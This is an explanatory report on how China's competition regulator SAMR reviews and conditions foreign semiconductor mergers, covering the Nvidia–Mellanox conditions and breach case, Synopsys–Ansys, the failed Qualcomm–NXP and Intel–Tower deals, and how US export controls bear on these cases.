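# China's antitrust actions on AI chips: Nvidia, Google and semiconductor mergers

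## How a Chinese regulator gets a say over foreign chip companies

In April 2020 Nvidia, the American company whose processors train and run many of the world's AI models, bought Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment that lets thousands of processors work as one system. Although neither company was Chinese, they had first needed approval from China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR). SAMR approved the deal with conditions, and in December 2024 it began investigating whether Nvidia had broken them. In 2025 it investigated Google and set conditions on another American deal, the purchase of the engineering-software company Ansys by Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips.

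SAMR took each of these actions under a competition statute that it applies to hundreds of mergers a year, most of them unrelated to chips. Many commentators treat the actions as moves in the technology rivalry between the United States and China, which may be right for at least some of them. It is hard to tell what is unusual about the chip cases without knowing what the statute allows.

### Who SAMR answers to

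China has had a competition statute, the Anti-Monopoly Law, since 2008. For the first ten years, three bodies enforced it. The Ministry of Commerce reviewed mergers, and the other two investigated how companies behaved. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) took over from all three in April 2018, according to Davis Polk's *Update on Establishment of Single Antitrust Agency in China* (2018). One very large chip deal was awaiting approval at the time.

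SAMR is a ministry-level agency directly under the State Council, China's cabinet. The Chinese government's *国家市场监督管理总局职能配置、内设机构和人员编制规定* (2018), which sets the agency's duties and staffing, also requires it to carry out the Communist Party leadership's policies on market regulation. Article 4 of the National People's Congress' *Anti-Monopoly Law of the People's Republic of China* (2022), the amended text now in force, likewise places antitrust work under the Party's leadership. SAMR is thus openly subject to political direction, but outsiders can rarely see whether anyone gave direction in a particular case. The agency's own merger rules, SAMR's *经营者集中审查规定* (2023), commit it to treating all companies equally.

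Courts have done little to check SAMR's merger decisions. A company that dislikes a decision can ask SAMR to reconsider and can then sue. The drugmaker Tobishi was the first merging company to sue, and it lost in March 2025. Lawyers at King & Wood, writing in Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), know of no successful appeal.

### Which mergers need consent

Merger control requires companies to notify a competition authority of a large merger and wait for clearance before closing it. The United States and the European Union have it too. China's version also applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in the Chinese market, under Article 2 of the Anti-Monopoly Law. Whether companies must notify SAMR of a merger depends first on their turnover, or annual sales.

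The State Council's *国务院关于经营者集中申报标准的规定* (2024) sets the current notification thresholds. Companies must notify the regulator of a deal if, in the previous year, at least two of them each had sales above 800 million yuan (about $112 million) in China and all of them together had sales above either 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in China. The rule applies regardless of nationality. King & Wood's lawyers point out that it applies even if the companies own nothing in China and the deal has no bearing on the Chinese market.

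Take two invented companies. An American chip designer sells 90 billion yuan of products a year, 15 billion of it in China. It wants to buy an Israeli maker of network cards that sells 8 billion yuan worldwide and 900 million in China. Together they sell 98 billion yuan worldwide, far above 12 billion, and each sells more than 800 million in China. They must notify SAMR and wait. Now lower the Israeli company's Chinese sales to 700 million yuan. Only one of the two clears the 800 million floor, so the duty disappears, however large the American buyer is. When a giant buys a small specialist, the specialist's sales in China settle the matter. (The floor was 400 million yuan until January 2024, so Nvidia and Mellanox faced a lower bar than these two would.)

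SAMR can review a deal even if it falls below the thresholds. Article 26 lets it demand a notification if there is evidence that the merger "has or may have" the effect of restricting competition. Lawyers call this a call-in, and SAMR used it on Synopsys and Ansys. It can also call in deals that closed long ago. In January 2025 it called in a purchase that the Chinese drug-ingredient supplier Wuhan Yongtong had completed in 2019, and six months later it ordered the company to undo it. The power has no time limit, so a foreign company with small Chinese sales cannot rule out a review just because its deal falls below the thresholds.

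### What SAMR weighs, and for how long

Article 33 lists six factors for SAMR to consider. Four are common in other countries' merger reviews: the companies' market shares and market power, how concentrated the market is, the effect on new entrants and technical progress, and the effect on consumers and other businesses. A catch-all covers anything else that affects competition. The remaining factor is the merger's effect on "the development of the national economy", which King & Wood's lawyers take to include the development of the relevant industries. They also write that reviews can extend to industrial policy and national security.

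If a merger would leave Chinese server makers dependent on one foreign chip supplier, SAMR can consider whether that supplier could raise prices or shut out rivals, as an ordinary competition analysis might. It can also consider how the dependence would affect an industry that the government wants to build up. If SAMR finds harm to competition, it must prohibit the merger unless the companies prove that the benefits to competition clearly outweigh the harm or that the merger serves the public interest. It may also approve the merger with conditions. Article 35 ties those conditions to reducing the harm to competition, so a condition meant purely to help Chinese industry would be hard to justify under the text. In practice, the two aims are difficult to separate, since a promise to keep supplying Chinese customers serves both.

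By law, SAMR has at most 180 days to review a deal: 30 for a preliminary review, 90 more if it decides to look further, and up to 60 more in certain circumstances, for instance if the companies agree. If SAMR lets a period run out without a decision, the companies may close the deal.

Reviews can take longer than these time limits suggest. The 30 days begin only when SAMR accepts the filing as complete, and it has no legal deadline for accepting, although King & Wood's lawyers say it normally takes one to two months. Since August 2022, Article 32 has also let SAMR stop the clock when the companies have not supplied required documents, when important new facts need checking, or when proposed conditions need more study and the companies ask for a pause. Companies that want their deal approved probably have little choice about asking for that pause.

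SAMR can pause a merger review for many months. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026) reports that SAMR accepted the filing of two grain traders, Bunge and Viterra, in January 2024 and cleared their merger in June 2025, after pausing the review for about 11 of those 17 months. It paused its review of a deal between two Japanese air-cargo carriers for 17 months. China Briefing's *China Merger Control Conditions* (2026) describes such delays as routine for deals approved with conditions. Neither the grain deal nor the air-cargo deal involved chips or an obvious dispute with Washington over technology, so a long wait alone is poor evidence that SAMR is acting for political reasons.

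### How delay becomes a veto

Merger agreements have an end date. If the companies lack a required approval by then, either side can usually cancel the deal, and the buyer often owes the seller a fee. A regulator can therefore end a merger without prohibiting it, by not deciding before that date. It then doesn't have to give the reasons that a prohibition requires, and the companies have no prohibition to challenge in court.

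The best-known case is Qualcomm's attempt to buy NXP. Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, agreed in October 2016 to buy the Dutch chipmaker for about $44 billion. In April 2018, the companies withdrew their Chinese application and refiled it at the request of the Ministry of Commerce (Qualcomm, 2018). That restarted the review, which the ministry had no power to pause at the time. The companies also extended the deal's deadline from 25 April to 25 July. In the meantime, SAMR took over merger review. By July, eight of the nine jurisdictions whose approval was required had approved the deal, but China said nothing as the deadline passed, according to *China's Silence Sounds Death Knell for Qualcomm's NXP Deal* (Guo, 2018). Without SAMR's approval, Qualcomm ended the agreement and owed NXP $2 billion in compensation (NXP, 2018).

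Qualcomm could hardly have closed the NXP deal without China's approval. Doing so would have been illegal there, and China accounted for nearly two-thirds of Qualcomm's revenue, according to a Reuters figure cited in BBC's *Qualcomm axes NXP deal after failing to get Chinese approval*.

It is less clear why SAMR held back. The trade war between the United States and China was escalating that summer, but King & Wood's lawyers recall that Chinese companies had complained throughout the review that Qualcomm would extend its patent-licensing business into mobile payments and self-driving cars, and that the remedies it had offered in Europe would not help them. That is a real competition argument, though it comes from a firm that practises before SAMR. Fortune (2018) reported that in December 2018 the White House announced a trade truce and said President Xi Jinping was open to approving the deal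 if Qualcomm tried again. Qualcomm replied that it was too late. The White House gave only one side's account of the conversation, but if it is right, Xi was willing to offer a merger clearance in trade talks, and the complaints about patents cannot have been the only reason SAMR held back.

Intel's purchase of Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli company that makes chips for other firms, ended the same way. The companies signed the $5.4 billion agreement in February 2022 and abandoned it in August 2023, a day after the deadline for completing it. Intel (2023) blamed the "inability to obtain in a timely manner the regulatory approvals required" and did not name a country. Tower did not name one either, saying it had received "no indications" about a required approval, in a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Intel drops multibillion-dollar deal to buy Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor*. The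 Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2023), identified the missing approval as China's. Intel paid Tower a $353 million termination fee. In this case there is not even a published complaint from Chinese customers to suggest a non-political explanation, and public information does not show whether China deliberately withheld approval or was slow to review the deal.

Foreign mergers usually pass review in Beijing, despite the two failed deals five years apart. SAMR concluded 706 merger reviews in 2025. It cleared 687 without conditions, in about 25 days on average, and about 190 of those (27.7 percent) were between foreign companies. The one merger it prohibited was a Chinese deal, but all five that it cleared with conditions were between foreign companies. After Qualcomm abandoned its purchase of NXP, the law firm McDermott guessed in *Merger Control in China Following the Termination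 of Qualcomm/NXP* that most deals would face no extra risk, but that very large ones involving American companies might, particularly in sensitive industries or where there was a genuine competition issue. That guess has held up reasonably well, except that smaller deals can now face the extra risk too.

### Three kinds of case

SAMR can still act against a foreign company after a merger has closed, and what it must show depends on the kind of case.

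If SAMR approved a merger on conditions, it can later investigate whether the company kept to them, which is the basis of its case against Nvidia. Such a case depends on the wording of the conditions and what the company did afterwards, and SAMR does not have to show from scratch that the company dominates a market.

SAMR can also pursue a company for closing a merger that it should have submitted for review. Whether a merger must be submitted usually depends on turnover, but SAMR can also require a company to submit a particular deal. Qualcomm is accused of closing its purchase of the Israeli car-chip company Autotalks after SAMR had done this.

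SAMR can investigate a company for abusing a dominant position even when there is no merger, and its 2025 investigation of Google appears to be of this kind. SAMR must define a market and show that the company dominates it and did something the law forbids dominant companies to do. Under Article 24, SAMR may presume dominance if the company has at least half the market, and the company then has to prove otherwise. The practices forbidden by Article 22 include charging unfairly high prices and, without good justification, refusing to deal with a customer or making a customer who wants one product buy another with it (tying). SAMR may suspend a case without a finding if it accepts commitments from the company, and may close the case once the company has carried them out.

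The same conduct can fit more than one of these. A company that promised not to tie two products and then ties them has broken its condition and may also have abused a dominant position. SAMR would probably find the broken promise easier to prove.

### Where American export controls come in

A foreign chip company may be unable to keep its promises to SAMR if its own government or Washington forbids a sale. US export controls require a seller to get a licence, which the government can refuse, before sending certain products, software and technical knowledge abroad. The Commerce Department runs the main set of controls, the Export Administration Regulations, which have required licences for the most powerful AI chips bound for China since October 2022.

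These regulations cover anything physically in the United States, whoever made it, and anything of American origin, wherever it is now. They cover foreign-made products only if they contain more than a set share of controlled American parts or software (25 percent by value for most goods going to China) or are the direct product of particular American technology or equipment. A network card designed in Israel and built in Taiwan might therefore not be covered. But if the company moves the design files to California, sending them to China becomes an export from the United States, and the company has to check whether it needs a licence. Where a company keeps its technology and does its development can still matter a great deal for less advanced products. It mostly no longer matters for the most advanced chips, because nearly every factory able to make them uses American tools and the 2022 rules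 cover the chips those factories produce.

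## Conditional approval: what Nvidia and Synopsys had to promise

SAMR took almost a year to approve Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. It received the filing on 24 April 2019. The companies asked to withdraw it on 9 February 2020, and SAMR accepted a new one three days later, according to Wallstreetcn's *The State Administration for Market Regulation has launched further antitrust investigations* (2025). Qualcomm had restarted its own review in the same way but never got a decision. SAMR approved Nvidia's deal on 16 April 2020, nine weeks after accepting the new filing, on seven conditions, two of which it kept confidential.

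In December 2026, Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress under oath that the company had also promised not to move key Mellanox technology to the United States. That promise may be one of the two confidential conditions. The public conditions are easier to assess because SAMR explained its concerns.

### The harm SAMR predicted

Nvidia's GPU accelerators, processors that do many calculations in parallel, did not compete with Mellanox's networking equipment, so the merger did not remove a competitor. But the products are used together, and the merged company could harm customers who wanted only one of them or rivals that sold only one. Competition lawyers call these conglomerate effects.

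SAMR thought the merger could restrict competition in the Chinese and global markets for GPU accelerators, specialised interconnect equipment and high-speed Ethernet adapters (the cards that connect a server to an ordinary network). EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia's Mellanox Deal* summarises the four kinds of harm SAMR predicted as forced bundles, refusals to supply, poorer compatibility with rival equipment and misuse of rivals' information.

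Suppose a Chinese cloud company wants Nvidia's accelerators but another firm's network equipment. Nvidia could refuse to sell it accelerators unless it also bought Mellanox equipment, or cut off its supply. Nvidia could also sell the accelerators but let them run badly on the other firm's network. To make its next product work with Nvidia's chips, the other firm may have to show Nvidia the design before launch, and Nvidia could pass the details to the competing engineers at Mellanox. A rival accelerator maker whose chips need to work with Mellanox's network could face the same problems in reverse.

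Mellanox's customers already included the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Tencent (Li, 2020, *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia's $6.9 Billion Deal*), so Chinese companies had reason to care about the merger. SAMR's concerns were ordinary ones for a competition regulator, but the European Commission had cleared the same deal without conditions in December 2019.

### The five public conditions

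Nvidia submitted commitments to SAMR, which made them legally binding on Nvidia, Mellanox and the combined company. They match the predicted harms fairly closely.

The condition on tying bars Nvidia from forcing customers in China to buy accelerators and Mellanox equipment together, or from adding other unreasonable terms. Customers must be free to buy and use either product alone. Nvidia also may not give worse service, prices or software features to customers who buy only one, according to the Chinese newspaper Global Times (2024). Without that last rule, Nvidia could evade the condition by offering the products separately on terms so unattractive that nobody would accept them.

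Under the supply commitment, Nvidia must keep selling the accelerators and networking equipment to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms, a standard common in patent licensing. The standard is flexible, so people can dispute whether a particular price or product meets it.

Nvidia must also give customers, distributors and equipment makers the opportunity to buy and stockpile its products for up to one year. *Nvidia/Mellanox*, by the law firm Akin Gump, called this the first time SAMR had required merging companies to guarantee that others could stockpile. Stockpiles would help in a shortage. They add little protection against Nvidia itself, because the supply commitment already forbids it to cut customers off unfairly, but they are more useful against an American export ban, which Nvidia could not prevent. Chinese buyers had recent reason to worry about such a ban,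 because Washington had put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019.

Another condition requires interoperability. Nvidia's accelerators must keep working with other firms' networking equipment, and Mellanox's networking equipment must keep working with other firms' accelerators.

Nvidia must also keep Mellanox's commitments to open-source communication software, which anyone can inspect and adapt. Some of this software sends data from one point to another. The rest handles collective operations, in which many processors combine their results, as they do constantly when training a large AI model. A rival accelerator could physically connect to a Mellanox network and still perform poorly if its maker could not adapt this software.

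The remaining public condition requires Nvidia to protect information that it receives from other manufacturers.

All five conditions are behavioural, meaning they govern how the merged company acts. A structural condition would require it to sell a business. A sale suits a merger between companies that overlap in one or two products, because a new owner can take over the overlapping part and compete. Here, it would have undone the deal, because Nvidia was buying Mellanox for its networking business.

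Behavioural conditions have the drawback of requiring years of monitoring. SAMR may check Nvidia's compliance itself or use a monitoring trustee, an outside party acting on its behalf. When a regulator orders a sale instead, its oversight can largely end once the sale is complete, whereas the conditions have given SAMR continuing legal power over Nvidia since 2020.

### Six years, or longer

The conditions on Nvidia have no fixed end date. They took effect when SAMR announced them, and Nvidia may apply for release after six years. SAMR then decides, taking into account the application and the state of competition in the market, and Nvidia must keep complying until SAMR agrees to release it.

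The six years ran out in April 2026. That December, Reuters reported in *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) that the conditions would remain binding unless SAMR formally removed them. Nvidia is in an awkward position to ask, because SAMR is investigating it for breaking these same conditions. SAMR could also refuse on ordinary competition grounds. Kim (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang Acknowledges Nonpublic Agreement With China Over Mellanox Deal*, credits the purchase with a pivotal role in Nvidia's dominance of the market for AI data centres, which is roughly what SAMR had feared.

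Akin Gump suggested that the confidential conditions might require Nvidia and Mellanox to keep their research and development separate. Rumours of such a remedy had circulated during the negotiations, but the firm said they were unsubstantiated.

### The promise to keep technology out of the United States

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave a closed-door interview to two committees of the House of Representatives on 2 December 2026. The interview was under oath, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), published with the transcript five days later.

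Teter testified that SAMR had threatened to block the Mellanox deal and that Nvidia had agreed not to move key technology from the Israeli company to the United States, as Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to 'Non Public' Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026) reported from the transcript. He said SAMR did not want Nvidia to "turn Mellanox technology into U.S. technology" that Chinese customers could no longer obtain.

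The concern makes sense because moving the technology to the United States could have brought it under American export controls. Keeping it in Israel gave Chinese buyers partial protection. Mellanox was already partly an American business, with headquarters in Sunnyvale, California, and Yokneam, Israel.

Teter's testimony is good evidence that Nvidia made the promise, because he was the company's own lawyer and was admitting something that embarrassed it in front of hostile lawmakers. It is weaker evidence of SAMR's motive, because he could only describe what Nvidia understood the agency to want. SAMR did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

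John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, made the promise public on the day of the interview. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar* (2026), he accused Nvidia of making "a secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" as a condition of the purchase. He did not say which technology the agreement covered, where that technology had to stay or whether it was still in force.

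Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed the description at a Senate hearing the next day. "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement," he said, as quoted by Shalev (2026) in *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*. Huang said Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where it had 2,500 people at the time of the purchase. Nvidia now has about 7,000 employees there. If Nvidia always meant to expand in Israel, it may have agreed because the promise required little of it, but that does not explain why SAMR asked for the promise.

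Whether it is fair to call the promise "secret" depends on where it was written down. If it is one of the two withheld conditions, Nvidia made it to a Chinese regulator, SAMR, as part of a merger decision published in 2020, and anyone who read that decision could see that Nvidia had accepted confidential terms. A separate side agreement would be closer to what Moolenaar described.

The answer also affects Nvidia's legal position. A withheld condition, like the public ones, would presumably bind the company until SAMR lifted it, and moving the technology could expose Nvidia to another case for breach. A side agreement might have different terms and a different end date.

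Reuters could not establish on 3 December whether the promise was one of the withheld conditions. The transcript reporting makes this more likely. The Associated Press describes the conditions as "non public" and the concession as "redacted in documents", both of which fit SAMR's decision. The old rumour about separate research and development also suggests a link, although a company can keep two research teams separate wherever they work. Teter's quoted explanation covers why SAMR wanted the promise but does not tie it to either withheld condition. The promise is probably one of those conditions, or part of one.

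Nvidia's promise to keep the technology in Israel is the hardest of its known commitments to explain as competition policy. Nvidia could refuse to sell a network card from Israel as easily as from California, which weakens any argument SAMR could make that the promise made Nvidia less likely to deny supply to Chinese customers. The location matters mainly if the American government blocks the sale.

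### Synopsys and Ansys: two sales and ten years of promises

SAMR used both kinds of condition when it approved Synopsys's $35 billion purchase of Ansys on 14 July 2025. Synopsys is one of the main suppliers of chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). Ansys makes simulation software, which predicts how a product will behave before anyone builds it.

Synopsys and Ansys sold mostly complementary products, but they competed in a few specialised areas. SAMR required Synopsys to sell its business in software for simulating optical and photonic devices, which work with light. Ansys had to sell PowerArtist, a program that helps chip designers estimate how much electricity a chip will use. For ten years, the merged company must also honour existing customer contracts, refrain from tying its products together and support industry-standard formats, according to MLex's *Synopsys-Ansys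 merger approved by China's SAMR with conditions* (2025).

Synopsys must also keep supplying Chinese customers with EDA software on fair and non-discriminatory terms, according to Schnitger Corp's *China finally grants approval for Synopsys+Ansys* (2025). Bloomberg's *Synopsys Set to Close $35 Billion Ansys Deal After China's Nod* (2025) reported that the company cannot reject these customers' requests to renew their contracts. Renewal matters to chip designers because they may have years of work stored in one company's tools and cannot easily switch mid-project. Standard formats make switching easier by letting designers move files into a competitor's program.

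The European Commission had approved the merger in January 2025 on condition of the same two sales. SAMR's other conditions went beyond what the Commission required.

| What the companies had to do | SAMR | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Sell Synopsys's optical and photonic software business | Yes | Yes |
| Sell Ansys's PowerArtist | Yes | Yes |
| Supply Chinese customers on fair and non-discriminatory terms | Yes | No |
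| Honour existing contracts and accept renewals | Yes | No |
| Refrain from tying products together | Yes | No |
| Keep supporting industry-standard formats | Yes | No |

The two sales look very much like ordinary merger control, because the US competition agency wanted divestitures too. On 28 May 2025, the FTC (2025) announced that it would require the companies to sell assets to protect competition in software for chip design and light simulation. The American company Keysight was the buyer of both businesses. In October, Synopsys (2025) said it had the remaining approvals for the sales and expected to complete them within about a week. The behavioural conditions will run until 2035.

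The conditions in the lower half of the table are not necessarily all industrial policy. A company with a wider range of products may well have more reason to tie them together, in Europe as much as in China. European and American regulators also tend to prefer making companies sell parts of their business to accepting long-term promises, partly because they do not want to supervise companies for a decade, so some of the difference is regulatory habit. The supply and renewal conditions are stronger evidence of industrial policy, because they guarantee Chinese chip designers continued access to foreign software that the Chinese government would have trouble replacing quickly.

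### Supply commitments in other chip mergers

In January 2022, between the two deals, SAMR approved AMD's purchase of Xilinx with conditions. AMD is an American rival of Nvidia, and Xilinx made chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. SAMR again barred tying and required the companies to keep supplying China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms and to preserve interoperability with other firms' products. These conditions are similar enough to the Mellanox ones to suggest that SAMR was working from a template.

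China has imposed behavioural conditions on a merger of direct competitors too. When the South Korean memory maker SK hynix bought Intel's flash-memory business, the EU and South Korean competition authorities cleared the deal without any issues, and Britain's cleared it after finding that strong competitors would remain. According to *Playing offence* (2023), China's regulator, SAMR, decided last and attached a range of behavioural conditions, as it usually does in semiconductor reviews.

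The chip deals that SAMR approves with conditions therefore follow a pattern, although these few cases cannot show how often it approves chip mergers without conditions. A supply commitment does not always need a political explanation, because a promise to keep selling is the obvious remedy when a merged company might stop selling to some customers. The right to stockpile and the promise about where technology stays go further than that remedy, and they are known only from the Mellanox deal.

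### When Washington stops the supply

Synopsys came close to promising China something that US export restrictions prohibited. On 29 May 2025, the day after the FTC announced its remedy, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department restricting its exports to China. The department rescinded the restrictions on 2 July, and Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore Chinese customers' access to the affected products. Customers had lost access to software for about five weeks, so Bloomberg understated what happened when it later wrote that Washington had "briefly considered" limiting such sales.

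SAMR was still reviewing the merger during those weeks. It approved the deal 12 days after the restrictions ended, and the companies closed it on 17 July. Trivium China's *China approves Synopsys-Ansys deal, signaling easing of US-China tensions* (2025) describes the merger as caught up in the US-China confrontation and says the approval ended months of uncertainty. Caixin's *China Approves Synopsys–Ansys Merger With Eight Conditions Amid Post-Sanctions Rebound* (2025) places the approval after the easing of the export bans.

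Synopsys could not have kept a commitment to supply Chinese chip designers while American law barred it from doing so. Lifting the restrictions removed that practical obstacle, so the sequence does not prove that SAMR was waiting for Washington to give way.

The commitment could become impossible to keep again if Washington brought the restrictions back before 2035. Schnitger Corp guessed that "fair and non-discriminatory" would mean something like "subject to US and Chinese law". That reading would be sensible, since neither Synopsys nor Nvidia can legally sell what its own government forbids. But SAMR makes the initial decision on whether a company has kept its promises, and a Chinese regulator has little obvious reason to accept an American export ban as an excuse.

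## Breach of conditions: the case against Nvidia

SAMR has published two short statements about the Nvidia case, and neither explains what Nvidia is supposed to have done. On 9 December 2024 it said it was investigating Nvidia on suspicion of violating the Anti-Monopoly Law and the 2020 decision that approved the Mellanox purchase. Wei Shilin, a competition lawyer in Beijing, told Global Times that day that it was not yet clear which condition was at issue. He thought a monitoring trustee might have found a problem, or SAMR might have found one in its own checks.

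In a one-sentence statement on 15 September 2025, SAMR announced that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in violation of the law and the 2020 decision, and that it would investigate further, according to the translation in Zhitong's *State Administration for Market Regulation* (2025). SAMR had previously only suspected a violation, but it still did not say which condition Nvidia had violated or name any product, customer or period. It did not mention a penalty either (Chan, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*, 2025). American and Chinese officials were holding trade talks in Madrid at the time.

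SAMR's 2023 merger rules give the phrases "preliminary investigation" and "further investigation" fairly exact meanings. The rules set out a two-stage procedure for mergers that companies carry out unlawfully, which includes breaking the terms of an approval. In the preliminary stage, SAMR decides whether there was a violation. In the further stage, it has 120 days from receiving the company's complete documents to assess whether the merger restricts or may restrict competition. So SAMR has already decided, at least provisionally, that Nvidia broke its conditions. It has yet to decide the effect on competition, which matters a great deal for the fine.

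### Nvidia's explanation

Nvidia has given the fullest account of SAMR's reasons. In its August 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia (2026) told investors that the regulators objected to its compliance with US export controls. Those controls required it to offer weaker products in China, which the regulators believed "discriminated unfairly against customers in the China market" and so broke the terms of the Mellanox approval. Nvidia's annual report from February gives the same account, according to a summary by Game Industry Library (2026). *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia missed an early December deadline for a newer quarterly report after finding weaknesses in its internal controls.

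Nvidia writes that the regulators "published" this finding, but SAMR's public statement does not mention export controls. SAMR probably gave Nvidia its reasons privately. SAMR's rules require it to notify a company in writing when it moves to the further stage, and Nvidia reports that Chinese regulators had asked about the company's sales and its efforts to supply the Chinese market.

There is some reason for caution about Nvidia's account, because the company would rather tell investors that China is punishing it for obeying American law than that it mistreated customers. It may also have left out other grounds. The account has little outside support. Heise's *China* cites a Bloomberg suggestion that the case may concern discrimination against Chinese companies.

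### How the chips got weaker

In August 2022 the US government required Nvidia to obtain a licence to sell its A100 and H100 accelerators to China. Fortune (2025) dates the restrictions from October of that year, when the Commerce Department issued general rules. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market with slower connections between processors. These chips were still capable, but less suited to training large AI models.

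In October 2023 the US government extended the licence requirement to chips above new performance thresholds. The new thresholds covered the A800 and H800, several other data-centre chips (the L4, L40 and L40S) and the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the thresholds. It had far less computing power than the H100 but a large amount of memory.

In April 2025, the US government extended its export licence requirements to the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

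The US government then loosened its controls and granted licences for some H20 sales from August 2025, but the Chinese government restricted the purchases and Nvidia could not sell its stock. Nvidia was planning another weakened chip for China, the RTX Pro 6000D, when China's internet regulator issued guidance against using Nvidia's products, according to TechRepublic's *Huang ‘Disappointed’ as Chinese Government Restricts Use of Nvidia AI Chips*.

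In January 2026 Washington conditionally allowed sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Chinese customers may receive at most half as many H200s as American customers buy, and Nvidia must show that the United States has enough of them, according to 李 and 李 in *施加种种限制,暴露“防华”心态 ,美有条件“放行”H200芯片*. Nvidia received licences for small amounts from February, but China restricted these sales as well. By August, Nvidia had shipped only a fraction of what the licences allowed.

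SAMR opened its case in December 2024 and announced its preliminary finding in September 2025. The conduct it objects to therefore probably dates from August 2022 to the summer of 2025, when American rules were the main obstacle to Nvidia's sales to China. SAMR would struggle to blame Nvidia for failing to supply chips that it had a licence to sell but that the Chinese government stopped customers from buying.

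### Did Nvidia break its promise?

If Nvidia has described the finding correctly, SAMR's argument goes roughly like this:

- Nvidia promised to keep supplying accelerators to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- From 2022 it sold Chinese customers weaker accelerators than it sold to customers elsewhere, which was discrimination.
- American law is no excuse, because the 2020 decision makes no exception for it.

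The promise seems to cover the A100 and H100, although Nvidia launched them in May 2020 and 2022, after SAMR's April 2020 decision. Nvidia could object that the condition requires it to "continue" supplying China, which might mean only the products already on sale. But the conditions refer to Nvidia's GPU accelerators as a category and last at least six years, and a promise limited to the models of April 2020 would soon have been worthless.

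Nvidia doesn't dispute that it sold weaker accelerators in China, but the problem is mostly limited to accelerators. In its August report, Nvidia describes export controls on its networking products as something Washington might impose in future, so it could apparently keep selling Mellanox's equipment separately. Heise points out, though, that the export ban covers servers that contain Mellanox equipment alongside restricted chips.

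The condition requires non-discriminatory supply "to the Chinese market", which leaves open whether SAMR should compare Chinese customers with one another or with American customers. Nvidia may well have complied under the first comparison, since the controls applied to all its Chinese customers. Under the second, it plainly treated Chinese customers differently by supplying them with weaker chips.

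SAMR's practice elsewhere helps Nvidia a little. The law firm Clifford Chance's *Overview of recent FRAND remedies in China* (2022) describes a supply commitment for solid-state drives, a type of data storage. Under that commitment, prices in China would not count as fair if they exceeded the average of the previous 24 months on equivalent terms. Fairness was therefore judged against past prices, not by comparison with American customers. But that commitment concerned price, and being unable to buy a product at all is a different complaint.

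SAMR's case is stronger on the question of foreign law. Akin Gump reviewed the conditions in 2020 and mentioned no exception for sales that another country forbids, and Wallstreetcn's translation of the main public conditions contains none. The two confidential conditions could still include an exception. That would give Nvidia an excellent defence, but Nvidia did not claim one in its August account of the case.

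SAMR and Nvidia both seem to have foreseen the problem. Akin Gump thought that SAMR had designed both the stockpiling right and the promise to maintain open-source software partly for the possibility of tighter US controls. Nvidia can argue that if SAMR expected Washington to cut off supply and gave customers a right to stockpile, it presumably understood that Nvidia would have to obey. SAMR can reply that Nvidia knew the risk and made the promise without reserving an exception. Testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer about keeping technology out of the United States supports both arguments, because it suggests that the two sides had discussed the danger.

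Other Chinese laws could also support either side. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations to carry out foreign restrictions that discriminate against Chinese citizens and organisations. SAMR has not publicly invoked this law against Nvidia, but it gives a Chinese agency a reason to reject compliance with American controls as an excuse. The Administrative Penalty Law, however, exempts a company from punishment if it can prove it was not at fault. Nvidia could argue that it had no lawful way to sell the stronger chips.

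SAMR might answer that Nvidia should have asked it to change the condition. SAMR's merger rules let it change or lift conditions while they are in force, and it must consider, among other factors, whether compliance has become impossible. The six-year wait before Nvidia could apply for release may have made such a request harder. There is no public record of whether Nvidia tried.

SAMR has a plausible case that Nvidia broke its promise if "non-discriminatory" means treating China no worse than other countries, but its case for a large penalty is weaker.

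### Tying and other possible grounds

Nvidia could have broken other conditions regardless of US government action. Tying is an obvious candidate because Nvidia had the market power to do it. According to Akin Gump, SAMR relied in 2020 on figures giving Nvidia 95 to 100 percent of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators and Mellanox 80 to 85 percent of the market for specialised interconnect equipment. A customer with almost nowhere else to buy accelerators would find it hard to refuse a bundle.

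Competition authorities outside China have had suspicions about Nvidia too. Zhitong's *NVIDIA is suspected of violating antitrust laws* (2024) notes that the US Justice Department had also sought to investigate the company, and reports antitrust officials' concern that Nvidia makes it harder for customers to switch suppliers. France's competition authority has also examined Nvidia. These inquiries make tying more believable, but no public evidence shows that Nvidia forced Chinese customers to buy Mellanox equipment.

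Nvidia sells complete servers that combine its accelerators and networking equipment, but this would clearly break the condition only if Nvidia refused to sell the parts separately. The US government also banned exports of many of the most tightly integrated systems to China, which leaves fewer sales in which Nvidia could have tied the products.

A breach of the rules on information may be easier to imagine. According to Zhitong, Mellanox must give competitors technical information about new products within 90 days of offering them, so that rival equipment can keep working with Mellanox's. Akin Gump says Nvidia had to keep its accelerator and networking teams completely separate and stop them from exchanging confidential information. The law firm thought this came close to running Mellanox as an independent business.

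Nvidia has since built much of its success on designing the two kinds of product to work together, which is presumably difficult with completely separate teams. If SAMR reads that requirement strictly, it could have a case unrelated to export controls. This is speculation, since neither SAMR nor Nvidia has mentioned it.

### How large a fine?

News reports have put the possible fine at 1 to 5 percent of annual sales or at up to 10 percent. The statute supports 10 percent as the normal maximum, but the fine could be trivial or several times that maximum.

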